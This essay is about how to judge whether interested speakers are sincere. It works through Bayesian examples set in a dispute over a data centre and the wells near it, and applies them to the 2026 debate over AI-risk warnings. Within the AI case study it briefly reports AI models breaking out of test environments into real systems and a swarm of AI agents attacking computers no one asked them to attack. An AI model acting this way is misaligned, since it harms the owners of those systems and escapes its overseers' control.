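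People who give something up for a view probably hold it, but people who give up nothing may be sincere too. An employee who thinks her company is dangerous may stay because she has children to feed or because she hopes to improve it. Sacrifices can also be misleading evidence of sincerity. Midgley risked his health for a claim he had good reason to doubt, and other people make up for their losses with fame, donations or a better job.

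Another test is whether people with nothing to gain say the same thing. Cole passes because Iris agrees with him about the wells. An honest insider can fail if only people inside a factory have seen the problem. Agreement from outsiders shows that an honest person could believe the claim, but not that this speaker does.

One test for a double standard is to compare how someone treated two studies of similar quality with opposite results. Martin would fail this test, but so might a fair-minded reader who checked one study harder because its result was surprising, or someone who openly wants more proof of safety than of danger. A skilled advocate can pass by being fair about every point that doesn't affect the outcome.

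Another test is whether people will say what would change their minds, as both groups in the AI forecasting project did. But a resident who objects on principle to losing farmland may have no answer, because her objection doesn't depend on any measurement. Someone insincere can also name a condition that nobody will ever meet, such as proof that a data centre carries no risk.

Sincere opposition should also ease when someone fixes the stated problem. If the company switched to a cooling system that took no groundwater and Martin went on objecting, his neighbours might conclude that the wells had never been his real reason. They could be wrong. He might have had three objections from the start and led with the one the council could consider, or he might not trust the company to keep its word. Cole, on the other hand, could easily pass the test if the landowner stopped paying him that week,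 because he could then say that the new cooling system had satisfied him.

Private papers can show that Cole doesn't believe what he says in public. Martin's diary would match his public statements, so only the equal-standards test would detect his motivated reasoning.

### Three tests combined

Suppose a sixth resident, Nora, tells the council that the wells will fall. She owns a small data centre in the next county and would lose customers to the new one. A listener gives even odds that she believes what she says, then learns three things. Years before she opened her business, she wrote to the local paper with the same warning. She paid extra to give her own centre a cooling system that uses no groundwater. When a councillor asks what would change her mind, she refuses to answer.

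The listener has to estimate how often a sincere person in Nora's position would have done each of these things, and how often an insincere one would. The percentages below are guesses, as they usually have to be.

| Evidence | If she is sincere | If she isn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old letter | 40 percent | 10 percent | 4 |
| The expensive cooling system | 60 percent | 30 percent | 2 |
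| Her refusal to answer | 50 percent | 75 percent | 2/3 |

Starting from even odds, the listener multiplies:

1 × 4 × 2 × 2/3 ≈ 5.3

Odds of 5.3 to 1 are a probability of about 84 percent, so Nora probably means what she says, even though she failed one of the three tests. If the old letter's ratio is only 2, the probability drops to 73 percent. Both figures are the chance that Nora is sincere, not the chance that the wells will fall.

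Multiplying in this way works only if each piece of evidence adds something new. For two pieces of evidence, A and B, the exact rule is

ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × ratio for B among people for whom A is already true

Suppose a reporter finds that Nora also gave a radio interview in the week her letter appeared, and a neighbour remembers her complaining about groundwater that month. Someone who had written the letter would probably have done both whether or not she meant it, so each has a ratio close to 1. A listener who instead gives each a ratio of 4 counts one fact three times and gets odds of 85 to 1, or 99 percent.

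The letter and the cooling system overlap too, though less obviously. After warning the county about groundwater in print, Nora would have been embarrassed to pump it even if she was insincere. If 80 percent of sincere letter writers and 60 percent of insincere ones would have bought the system, the ratio for the purchase falls from 2 to 1.3, and the final probability that she is sincere falls from 84 percent to 78 percent.

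### A resignation, an essay and a "hoax"

In the summer of 2026 the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, reported that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at both companies, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people.

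The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon said they were not a "marketing stunt". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

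That weekend Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. In 2023 he had seen little sense in a pause, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He said he had changed his mind because AI was now speeding up the development of its own successors, and because a swarm of AI agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

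Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably.

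On Monday 14 September, President Trump wrote a series of posts calling fears about AI a hoax and part of a "sick conspiracy" against America. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and asked why chief executives would want regulations that could cripple their own companies. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Trump then phoned a technology conference in Los Angeles and told the audience by speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

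His adviser David Sacks, a technology investor and co-host of the *All-In* podcast, had already attributed the alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden administration officials. In the week of Coxon's resignation, he and his co-hosts suggested that the outcry was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, connected with the coming elections and competition from open-source AI, which anyone can download. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks also suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation.

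Sacks gave a different diagnosis in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, saying, "I think this is becoming a panic." The warnings can be both a psyop and a panic if a few people stage a campaign and many others believe it, but widespread fear alone is not evidence of a psyop. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

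### How a warning could pay

One answer to Trump's question is that a company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. Philip Morris, then the largest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration. Competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because its limits on advertising would make it hard for anyone to catch up.

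Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) makes a careful case of this kind against Amodei. Anthropic was ahead in the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and a speed limit tends to keep the leader in front. The company was already doing much of the testing that it wanted the government to require of everyone. The outside evaluators would probably earn far less than the company engineers working beside them, and might hope to be hired there. Karpf compares these evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. He would prefer that regulators enforce the law and make companies pay for harm.

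Karpf also applies the test of costs. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a possible market of more than $30 trillion. Karpf writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public", and the company did go public in November. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) adds that Anthropic had removed from its charter a pledge to halt development if it couldn't control the risks. Amodei promises in his own essay that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

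Karpf makes a good argument about whose interests the plan serves, and it is a reason not to let Anthropic write the rules. It proves little about Amodei's sincerity, and Karpf doesn't use it that way. He says he believes that Amodei believes what he is saying, but that his concern comes second to commercial ambition.

Amodei's explanation for not stopping alone is that a careful company that left the field would hand it to authoritarian governments and deprive people of the benefits. An honest person could fail the test of costs for this reason. A self-deceived executive would also give this explanation, because it lets him keep his company while still fearing the technology. The company's refusal to stop is therefore evidence against the idea that Amodei puts safety above everything else, but very weak evidence about whether he is afraid.

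Some of the sacrifices are real but small. In October Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. This goes further than a promise, but a company that wanted its rivals to accept the same arrangement would have good reason to go first.

The cruder theory, that AI companies are working together to get themselves regulated, fits poorly with the industry's political donations. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a political group that favours AI regulation, but Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, is among the largest donors to Leading the Future, which campaigns against most of it. In 2025 Anthropic also backed a California law whose heaviest duties fall only on AI developers with revenue above $500 million a year. A company trying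 to crush start-ups would want the heaviest duties to fall on smaller developers, although this doesn't answer Karpf, who is talking about Anthropic's large rivals.

### Alexander's three arguments

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026), a psychiatrist and popular blogger, replies to three theories about why AI companies talk about danger: to make their products sound powerful, to distract people from present harms, and to get rules that shut out competitors. He calls all three "clearly false". He is not neutral, because he helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI may wipe out humanity, with Daniel Kokotajlo, whom he uses as an example in his reply.

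One test of sincerity is whether people without the suspected motive hold the same view. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at the main AI conferences, most of them academics, more than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad at 10 percent or more. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work on the methods behind modern AI, both began warning the public in 2023. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, isn't worried, and runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

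This is strong evidence that companies didn't invent the fear. Alexander counts Hinton as unaffiliated, but Hinton worked for Google until he resigned in 2023, which makes him a better example of someone who gave up an interest. Several of the former employees on Alexander's list know each other and have read the same writers, so their views are not fully independent. The survey is stronger evidence because it covers researchers well beyond that circle, even if worried researchers were somewhat more likely to fill it in.

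His next argument is that the executives were worried before they had companies. In October 2013, Amodei talked with the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to deal with the danger, and a 62-page record of the conversation survives. Amodei did not work in technology at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he joined the field in 2014 and was working on its risks by 2016. In a 2017 podcast interview, when he was an ordinary OpenAI employee, he said he worried about an arms race between companies and hoped they could cooperate.

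The 2013 record nearly settles whether Amodei made up his fear for Anthropic's benefit, because Anthropic didn't exist until 2021 and few people would invent a fear to help a company eight years before it was founded. Given that record, the 2016 work and the 2017 interview, like Nora's radio interview, add little, because someone with that concern in 2013 would probably still have had it a few years later.

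But a person can hold a fear long before supporting a particular policy to address it. Amodei was worried in 2013, thought a pause made little sense in 2023, and came out for a slowdown when his company was in the lead. A critic can accept everything in the old record and still ask what changed. The 2017 evidence is relevant to that question. Amodei hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who told OpenAI's executives that they might avoid a "catastrophic" arms race by forming a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body. That proposal is close to the second and third steps of the 2026 plan, and Amodei could not then have profited from it as the head of a rival company. Hedley recalls that Brockman kept asking in the meeting how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

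Alexander's remaining argument is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". The events of September give him some support. Within two days of Coxon's posts a senator wanted to pause the whole industry, and within a week the president was attacking the people who had warned him. A company trying to raise its share price could have chosen something safer. But this argument is the weakest of the three, because companies do adopt foolish strategies, and the warnings could have been a plan that backfired.

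Private papers would be better evidence than any of this, and a few exist. In May 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was almost certainly no, and suggested that someone other than Google should get there first. The email, which came out in a lawsuit, suggests that his worry was real, but the same paragraph also included a business plan. An executive who thought the warnings were only marketing might have said so in a memo, and nobody in this dispute appears to have produced one. However, such a memo could take decades to surface, as the tobacco industry's did.

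### A heartfelt member of a campaign

Ben Goertzel, a veteran AI researcher, thinks Coxon was sincere but that the public was still misled. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, says Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt", but that the resignation was part of a well-organised effort to manipulate the media. He attributes this effort to people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety.

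Goertzel points out that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics through technology. The college has reportedly received money from the movement's funds. In 2022 Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the movement's largest donors. Goertzel takes that figure from another group's reading of the foundation's filings and calls it "online gossip at this point". He adds that 80,000 Hours, a careers group in the movement, has for years advised bright young people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from inside.

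These facts make it more likely that Coxon meant what he said, because they suggest that he was worried about AI before OpenAI or Anthropic paid him anything. A scholarship of about $20,000 is also a poor explanation for his behaviour in 2026. According to the account Goertzel repeats, Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, and Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars.

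They weaken the story of an ordinary programmer who took a fresh look at his work and was horrified. If Coxon had joined the industry unworried and left frightened, that would suggest he had seen something frightening inside. But if he was already frightened when he arrived, he might well have left frightened whatever he saw, so his fear is weaker evidence about the companies. He may still be a good witness to particular things that happened there. He had also spent only a few months at Anthropic, after about three years at OpenAI.

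The timing is harder to interpret than Sacks and Goertzel suggest. Two more months at Anthropic would have taken Coxon past the midterm elections. He may have left early to influence them, or because he thought the matter couldn't wait. Both explanations fit the date, and both imply that he believes what he is saying, since hardly anyone would give up a fortune to influence an election over an issue they considered imaginary.

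Organisation is not a sign of bad faith either. A sincere person who wants to be heard will choose his moment, draft his posts carefully and ask his friends to share them, and Yandle's Baptists presumably organised too. Showing that Coxon was insincere would require a message in which he doubted the danger, or a payment for saying something he didn't believe. Showing that he hid an aim would require evidence that he concealed his earlier views when asked about them. Goertzel complains that the background was missing from how Coxon presented himself, which is a fair criticism of the coverage and possibly of Coxon.

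Goertzel has an interest of his own. *Never work with children or animals … or humans* describes him as the founder and chief executive of SingularityNET, an AI organisation that a general slowdown could hurt. His comment about heartfelt fear passes the tests for sincerity, because he conceded a point that would have been convenient to deny.

### Ten thousand tweets

Much the same evidence exists about the people who accused Coxon. Tyler Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts attacking AI safety advocates. Johnston sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine had been in use for some time and increased sharply immediately after Coxon's resignation.

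Many of the busiest accounts belonged to people or groups with ties to the AI industry or the White House. They included the *All-In* podcast, Leading the Future, and Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that helps fund Leading the Future. In *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, Basu (2026) calls the alliance between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley a "marriage of convenience". Johnston concludes that the accusation of running a paid influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

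Johnston founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter safety practices at AI companies, so he is on the side these accounts were attacking. He concedes that many groups on his side are well funded and deserve scepticism. He also reports that some of the most frequent posters had no known link to the industry, and that a few were on the political left.

The analysis shows that people with an interest in avoiding regulation did much of the posting. The jump after 8 September shows very little about coordination. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, because a thread with 173 million views would have drawn a reaction from a coordinated campaign or from hundreds of annoyed people who had never spoken to each other. Johnston searched for accounts pushing one message and found that they were pushing it together. The same search among AI safety advocates that week would surely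 have produced a similar graph, and without that comparison nobody can say which side was more coordinated.

The equal-standards test is awkward for both sides. Sacks's theory treats safety groups' funding as a reason to distrust them. The connections are real. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, notes that Open Philanthropy, a foundation linked to effective altruism, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and that Anthropic's early staff and funders had close ties to the movement. But anyone who dismisses Coxon over a scholarship should also dismiss Sacks, who has invested in technology companies for years. Critics who reject Sacks's views because of his investments, in turn, have to explain why Anthropic's employees, who own shares in the company, should be listened to.

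Sacks may well believe his theory. In October 2025 he had already accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation, so he didn't invent the charge in response to Coxon. His investments could still be a cause, because he had them before he made that accusation. Trump has also called the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments hoaxes. He would probably use the word for any claim that threatened something he valued, true or not, so his use of it here is poor evidence about AI and poor evidence that he is lying. Forlini reports that his administration fears a fall in the stock market and losing ground to China. Those fears are reasons to want the danger to be small, and he may sincerely believe that it is.

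Some people who dismiss the warnings also dislike the AI industry. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026), the technology journalist Karl Bode calls the prospect of extinction "completely unsubstantiated" and accuses Altman and Musk of exploiting the fear. He thinks the real scandal is that American regulators no longer work. Bode shows that someone with nothing to gain from AI can be sceptical, just as Alexander's academics show that such people can be worried. His argument only partly addresses Amodei's essay, because he spends much of it denying that software is about to become conscious, and the agents Amodei describes wouldn't need to be conscious to break into networks. Bode himself regards the fear of automated hacking as largely genuine.

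One of Amodei's claims should become easier to judge by September 2027. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If nothing like it is possible by then, observers can see whether he revises his timetable or explains the failure away. But he claims only that such an attack could happen, and one that never happens might still have been possible. Karpf predicts that Anthropic will revise its proposals when they get in its way, and the company's treatment of its new evaluators will be an early test of that prediction.

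### Critics with something to lose

Many critics of AI have a stake in it, as companies and politicians do. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, a group from a philosophy and psychology lab at Boston University that includes the philosopher Joshua May, think executives who predict wonders from AI aren't necessarily lying and have more likely "drunk their own Kool-Aid". They make the same diagnosis of many academics, writers and artists who attack AI. In their view, these critics are anxious and angry because AI threatens their income and status, so they accept weak arguments against it that they would normally see through. Other writers then get attention by supplying such arguments.

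The essay doesn't measure anyone's reasoning, so its account of critics is a hypothesis, but several of its examples test sincerity by looking at conduct. In two of them, people seem to have taken up an argument after they had a motive to use it. Data centres existed for decades, but environmental objections to them surged only when people had come to dislike AI for other reasons. Many intellectuals who used to defend music sharing and remixing against strict copyright now want strict copyright for the text and pictures that AI companies use in training.

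An honest critic can reply that data centres have multiplied since AI took off, so the worry could have grown with the problem. A teenager who copies a song is also different from a company that copies a library and sells the result, so someone can object to the company's copying without having changed any principle.

Comparing the climate impact of different activities is a more direct test for a double standard. Kumar and colleagues estimate that a year of heavy chatbot use produces about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, while the average American is responsible for about 14 tonnes, and that an hour of television uses as much energy as 120 questions to a chatbot. Someone who gives up chatbots for the climate but streams films every evening is applying a double standard. The comparison doesn't show a double standard in someone concerned about the rapid growth of the whole industry. The essay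 treats that concern as a stronger but inconclusive argument.

They apply their diagnosis to their own profession. Some of them are professors who have had to redesign courses because students hand in essays written by AI, so they have the same reasons as other academics to resent AI. That counts a little in their favour, although an essay telling intellectuals that they are biased can also attract attention. They also say that pointing out critics' motives doesn't refute the critics' arguments, and they spend most of the essay answering those arguments.

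Their best test of the complaint that AI companies stole artists' work is to imagine an image generator as good as today's but built without anyone's pictures. Nobody could call it theft, yet it would take as many commissions from illustrators. A real version of the test is possible whenever a company trains a system only on pictures it has paid for. An illustrator who then drops her objection was probably worried about consent or payment. One who still objects may distrust the company's account of where the pictures came from, or she may be afraid of losing her living, which she could say openly, as the croppers did.

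## What a speaker's motive shows about the argument

If the illustrator does say openly that she is afraid of losing her living, a defender of image generators might reply that this fear explains her complaint about consent, and treat the complaint as answered. Critics of a technology reason the same way when they learn who pays one of its defenders. Some steps in this reasoning are much weaker than others.

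### From a wish to a false claim

Take Martin, who hates the data centre and says that it will lower the wells. The argument against him runs like this:

1. Martin wants it to be true that the wells will fall.
2. That wish produced his belief.
3. Beliefs produced by wishes don't track the truth: he would have believed the same thing whatever the facts were.
4. So his belief is unjustified.
5. So the wells won't fall.

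The conclusion doesn't follow, even if everything before it is true. Philosophers call this mistake the genetic fallacy, judging whether a claim is true by where it came from. If Martin's belief has nothing to do with the water, it isn't evidence about the water either way. Suppose a listener put the chance of a drop at 20 percent and raised it to 27 percent after hearing him. If she then learns that he would have said it whatever the studies showed, she should return to 20 percent. To go lower, she would need a reason to think that people like Martin make such claims more often when they are false than when they are true.

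The writer C. S. Lewis complained about this habit in a 1941 essay and named it "Bulverism" after an imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. In Lewis's story, five-year-old Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man." The father is right, but Bulver learns from her reply that he can win arguments without refuting anyone.

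Lewis's other example is a man who thinks he has a large balance at the bank. The only way to find out whether this is wishful thinking is to do the sum. If his figure is wrong, his wishes may help explain the mistake. This works for sums, but a councillor can't redo a groundwater model in an evening and may have to decide whom to believe.

The earlier steps need evidence too. Wanting a conclusion doesn't show that the wish produced the belief. Helen has good reason to want the council to think her house will lose value, and it probably will. In Thaler's experiment, the average wish changed the odds by a factor of only about 1.2. Martin's word has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so it is still weak evidence for what he says.

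### True beliefs held for bad reasons

The philosophers Carter and McKenna give the best defence of inferring that a belief is unjustified from the fact that a wish produced it. In *Skepticism Motivated*, they argue that politically motivated reasoning can leave a belief unjustified even when the belief is true and the person has excellent evidence for it.

Carter and McKenna's main case is Tim, a student who accepts whatever the people around him approve of. His family admires climate science, so he hears good evidence that human activity is warming the planet, and he believes it. A second student has the same character, but his family scorns climate science, and he believes the opposite. The second student's belief is plainly flawed, and Carter and McKenna think Tim's is too. He has good reasons for it, but he accepts them only because his family does.

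One objection is that Tim is sensibly deferring to people who know more. Carter and McKenna reply that he is reasoning well if he has grounds for thinking those people are likely to be right, but not if he trusts them because they share his values, which is no sign that they know about temperatures. Following one's own side works for some subjects and fails for others, as in a 2011 survey by Kahan and two colleagues that Carter and McKenna cite. People on the American left were much more likely than those on the right to recognise the scientific consensus on global warming. But only 20 percent of the left thought most scientists agreed that nuclear waste could be buried safely, compared with 37 percent of the right, although the National Academy of Sciences had reported such a consensus.

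Another objection is that Tim does base his belief on the evidence, unlike a racist juror who ignores sound testimony and convicts out of prejudice. To answer it, Carter and McKenna describe Rae, who thinks only French mapmakers are reliable. She dismisses three pieces of evidence for a claim when she reads them in an Italian's work, but believes the claim later that day when she finds the same three in a Frenchman's. She now has good evidence and relies on it, but few people would call her belief justified.

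The argument is convincing about Tim and Rae, but it is less clear how many real people resemble them. The surveys and experiments behind it mostly can't separate the effect of a wish from the effect of an honest difference in whom people trust. Carter and McKenna grant that their cases are highly simplified and that real people's reasons may be more complicated. They present the argument as a serious worry rather than a proof.

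Even at full strength, it does not show that the claim is false. On their account, Tim's belief that the planet is warming is unjustified, but the planet is still warming. If Martin is like Tim, his belief is unjustified too, but his neighbours have still learned nothing about the wells.

### How much proof to ask for

Values can also influence a belief without making it unreasonable. The philosopher Heather Douglas argues this using the idea of inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. Hicks explains in *Alternatives to Antagonism* that the amount of evidence people demand should depend on how bad it would be to wrongly accept the claim and how bad it would be to wrongly reject it. Someone who thinks that cutting emissions would be cheap and that a hotter climate would be disastrous can reasonably act on less evidence than someone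 who thinks the reverse.

A little arithmetic shows how far this can separate two people. It makes sense to act as though a claim is true when

odds that the claim is true > cost of wrongly accepting it ÷ cost of wrongly rejecting it

Ruth's well is her only source of water, and a proposed data centre might dry it up. She thinks a dry well would be nine times as bad as turning the data centre away needlessly, so odds of 1 to 9, or a 10 percent chance, are enough for her to oppose it. A builder who has piped water and needs the work thinks turning it away needlessly would be twice as bad as his neighbours' wells running dry, so he wants odds of 2 to 1, or 67 percent. Suppose both read the studies and put the chance that the wells will run dry at 30 percent. Ruth tells the council that the evidence is strong enough to refuse the permit, and the builder says it is far too weak. Each could accuse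 the other of motivated reasoning, even though they agree on the risk to the wells.

In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed keeping values out of science by having scientists report probabilities and leave the decision to others. Douglas replied in 2000 by citing studies of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, in which pathologists disagreed about which slides of rat livers showed cancer. Whoever classifies a doubtful slide risks either missing a cancer or reporting one that isn't there, and has to take that risk before there is any probability to report.

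In Douglas's view, a wish does not count as evidence. Ruth's fear for her well can justify asking for less proof, but not raising her estimate from 30 percent to 60. Outsiders can look for this difference, because a person who is only setting a standard of proof should be able to give the same estimate as an opponent and then explain why it is enough. Martin can't do that because his wish has changed his estimate.

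The values can also be mistaken. Hicks notes that Douglas's account treats them as given, and people may give too much weight to one kind of consequence. Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's researcher, demanded very strong proof that leaded petrol was harmful. That standard might have suited someone who stood to lose sales. Nobody consulted the people breathing the exhaust, who would probably have chosen a different standard.

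### What a listener can check

A speaker's motive matters much more when listeners have to take the speaker's word. Fallacy Files, a website about errors in reasoning, uses celebrity endorsements as an example. An endorsement is testimony, so payment lowers its value, often to nothing. Payment doesn't lower the value of an argument, because anyone can examine the argument regardless of who makes it.

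Most real arguments contain some parts that listeners can check and others that they must take on trust. Suppose a company wants to build a data centre, and its engineer tells the town council that rain adds 900 million litres a year to the groundwater, that the town uses 500 million, and that the data centre would use 300 million. The engineer concludes that the wells are safe. Anyone can check that 500 and 300 add up to less than 900, but nobody at the meeting measured the rain. The engineer also assumes that the yearly total is what matters, but wells may run dry in August and refill in December.

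Bondy (2016) explains in *Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments* that listeners normally accept a speaker's premises because people are usually truthful when they have nothing to gain. If the speaker has something to gain, as the engineer does from their salary, listeners with no other information can reasonably doubt the figures. Bondy thinks a motive probably never gives them a reason to doubt the step from the premises to the conclusion. Once someone finds the 900 million in an independent survey, the salary is no longer a reason to doubt that figure either.

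Even mathematicians, who need trust less than most people, rely on a speaker not to leave out anything important. *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* (2020) describes an experiment in which Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos showed people an informal argument, short of a proof, that a string of a million sevens occurs somewhere in the digits of pi. Research mathematicians found it significantly more persuasive when they knew it came from Tim Gowers, a leading mathematician. One explained that Gowers would presumably have mentioned any evidence on the other side.

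### The discount for an interested witness

How much a listener should discount an interested speaker's claim depends on how much more likely the speaker is to make it if it is true than if it is false. Cole would say the same thing either way, so his word has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives the listener no evidence. Most interested speakers are less extreme, and what they say against their interest can be much stronger evidence than what they say in favor of it.

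Suppose the company's engineer is loyal but not shameless. If the wells will fall, there is a 20 percent chance that the engineer will admit it in public. If they won't, there is a 1 percent chance that the engineer will mistakenly say in public that they will.

| The engineer's statement | Chance if the wells will fall | Chance if they won't | Likelihood ratio | A listener who began at 20 percent |
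|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The wells will fall" | 20 percent | 1 percent | 20 | 83 percent |
| "The wells are safe" | 80 percent | 99 percent | 0.8 | 17 percent |

The listener expected the reassurance, so it hardly changes what they believe. The admission is five times as strong as Iris's testimony. An interest therefore makes a speaker's convenient statements weaker evidence and their inconvenient ones stronger, so an interested speaker can still be a useful witness.

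A listener who gives extra weight to statements against the speaker's interest has to identify that interest correctly. A company may benefit from warning about its own product if the warning leads to regulation. Philip Morris, for example, supported tobacco regulation that hurt its competitors more than itself. The speaker also has to know the subject. An engineer who has never studied groundwater may say that their own project endangers it and be wrong.

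Often the witness is reporting a piece of evidence, such as a test result, rather than giving an opinion. In *A defense of Columbo* (2010), the physicist Giulio D'Agostini works out how to allow for this with a "lie factor", written λ. It is the chance that the witness would report the evidence if it didn't exist, divided by the chance that the witness would report it if it did. Let *p* be the chance that the evidence exists if the claim is true, and *q* the chance that it exists if the claim is false. If the witness's honesty doesn't otherwise depend on the claim, the report has a likelihood ratio of

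[*p* + λ(1 − *p*)] ÷ [*q* + λ(1 − *q*)]

Suppose a pumping test would show a drop 80 percent of the time if the wells were in danger and 10 percent of the time if they weren't. A listener who sees the drop herself has evidence that is 8 times as likely if the wells are in danger as if they aren't. If she hears about the drop from someone with a lie factor of 0.1, meaning he would report a drop 10 percent of the time when the test showed none, the ratio is 4.3. With a lie factor of 0.5, it is 1.6.

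The formula also caps the ratio at 1 ÷ λ. A report from a witness with a lie factor of 0.1 can't multiply anyone's odds by more than 10, however decisive the test would be to someone who saw it. An interested speaker with strong evidence therefore has a good reason to share the data and let people check it.

### True facts chosen by an advocate

A speaker can mislead people without saying anything false. Suppose the council lets each speaker present three studies, and an opponent of the data centre accurately describes three that predict lower water levels in the wells. Their weight as evidence depends on how many other studies he had to choose from.

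Suppose the studies are independent, and each predicts a drop 60 percent of the time if the wells will fall and 20 percent of the time if they won't. A randomly chosen study that predicts a drop has a likelihood ratio of 3, and three such studies have a combined ratio of 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. But if the speaker searched ten studies for three that predict a drop, he would probably find them if the claim were true, and quite often even if it were false.

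| Studies to choose from | Chance of finding three that predict a drop, if the wells will fall | The same, if they won't | Likelihood ratio | A listener who began at 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22 percent | 0.8 percent | 27 | 87 percent |
| 10 | 99 percent | 32 percent | 3.1 | 43 percent |
| 20 | Over 99.9 percent | 79 percent | 1.3 | 24 percent |

The same three true facts can raise a listener's confidence in a claim to 87 percent or barely change it, depending on how the speaker selected them. Doctors face this problem when a drug company publishes only its successful trials.

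An advocate can even weaken his case by showing too few studies. Suppose he searched all ten studies, would have shown three that predict a drop if he could, and came back with two. The chance that exactly two of the ten predict a drop is about 1 percent if the wells will fall and 30 percent if they won't. The ratio is about 1/28, so the listener should lower the probability that the wells will fall from 20 percent to below 1 percent. A listener who took him for a neutral speaker with two worrying studies would have raised it.

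Choosing evidence isn't always a sign of bad faith. Hicks describes an argument by the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz that when causes are complicated, "all uses of facts are selective". No computer model can include the whole climate, so modellers have to decide what to leave out, and more than one choice may be defensible. People who dislike the results are more likely to notice these choices, and they are sometimes right to question them.

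A listener can ask a speaker who cites three studies how many there were and how he chose those three. She can also listen to the other side's advocate, who has a strong motive to present the studies he left out. This works only if both sides have the resources to search for studies.

### When a charge of bias is fair

Textbooks used to treat every *ad hominem*, an attack on the person making an argument, as a fallacy. Many argumentation theorists now think some of these attacks are reasonable. Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, discuss a woman called Wilma, who argues that reports of acid rain are exaggerated and that preventing it would cost too much. Bob points out that she is a director of a coal company, which she hadn't mentioned.

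Krabbe and Walton think Bob has made a useful contribution. After his remark, Wilma has to give people some reason to rely on her. But the remark should not end the debate. Wilma might admit that people would expect a coal director to say this, and then cite an investigation by an independent agency, which Bob would have to respond to.

If directors of coal companies could never meet that burden, critics could fault Wilma whatever she said about acid rain. When she calls it a small problem, they say that her company pays her to think so. If she called it a serious problem, they would ask why she works for a company that causes it. People in technology disputes are often in the same position. When AI executives warned about AI, critics accused them of promoting their products or of hypocrisy for building them. If the executives had played down the danger, critics would have accused them of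 protecting their sales.

Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, lists questions to ask about ad hominem attacks. They include whether the argument depends on the speaker's credibility, and whether the critic wants people to reject the conclusion or only to give the speaker's word less weight. Walton's example is a parent who smokes and tells a child not to. The child can fairly question the parent's sincerity. But if the parent has shown the child evidence of diseased lungs, the parent's smoking is no reason to think smoking is safe.

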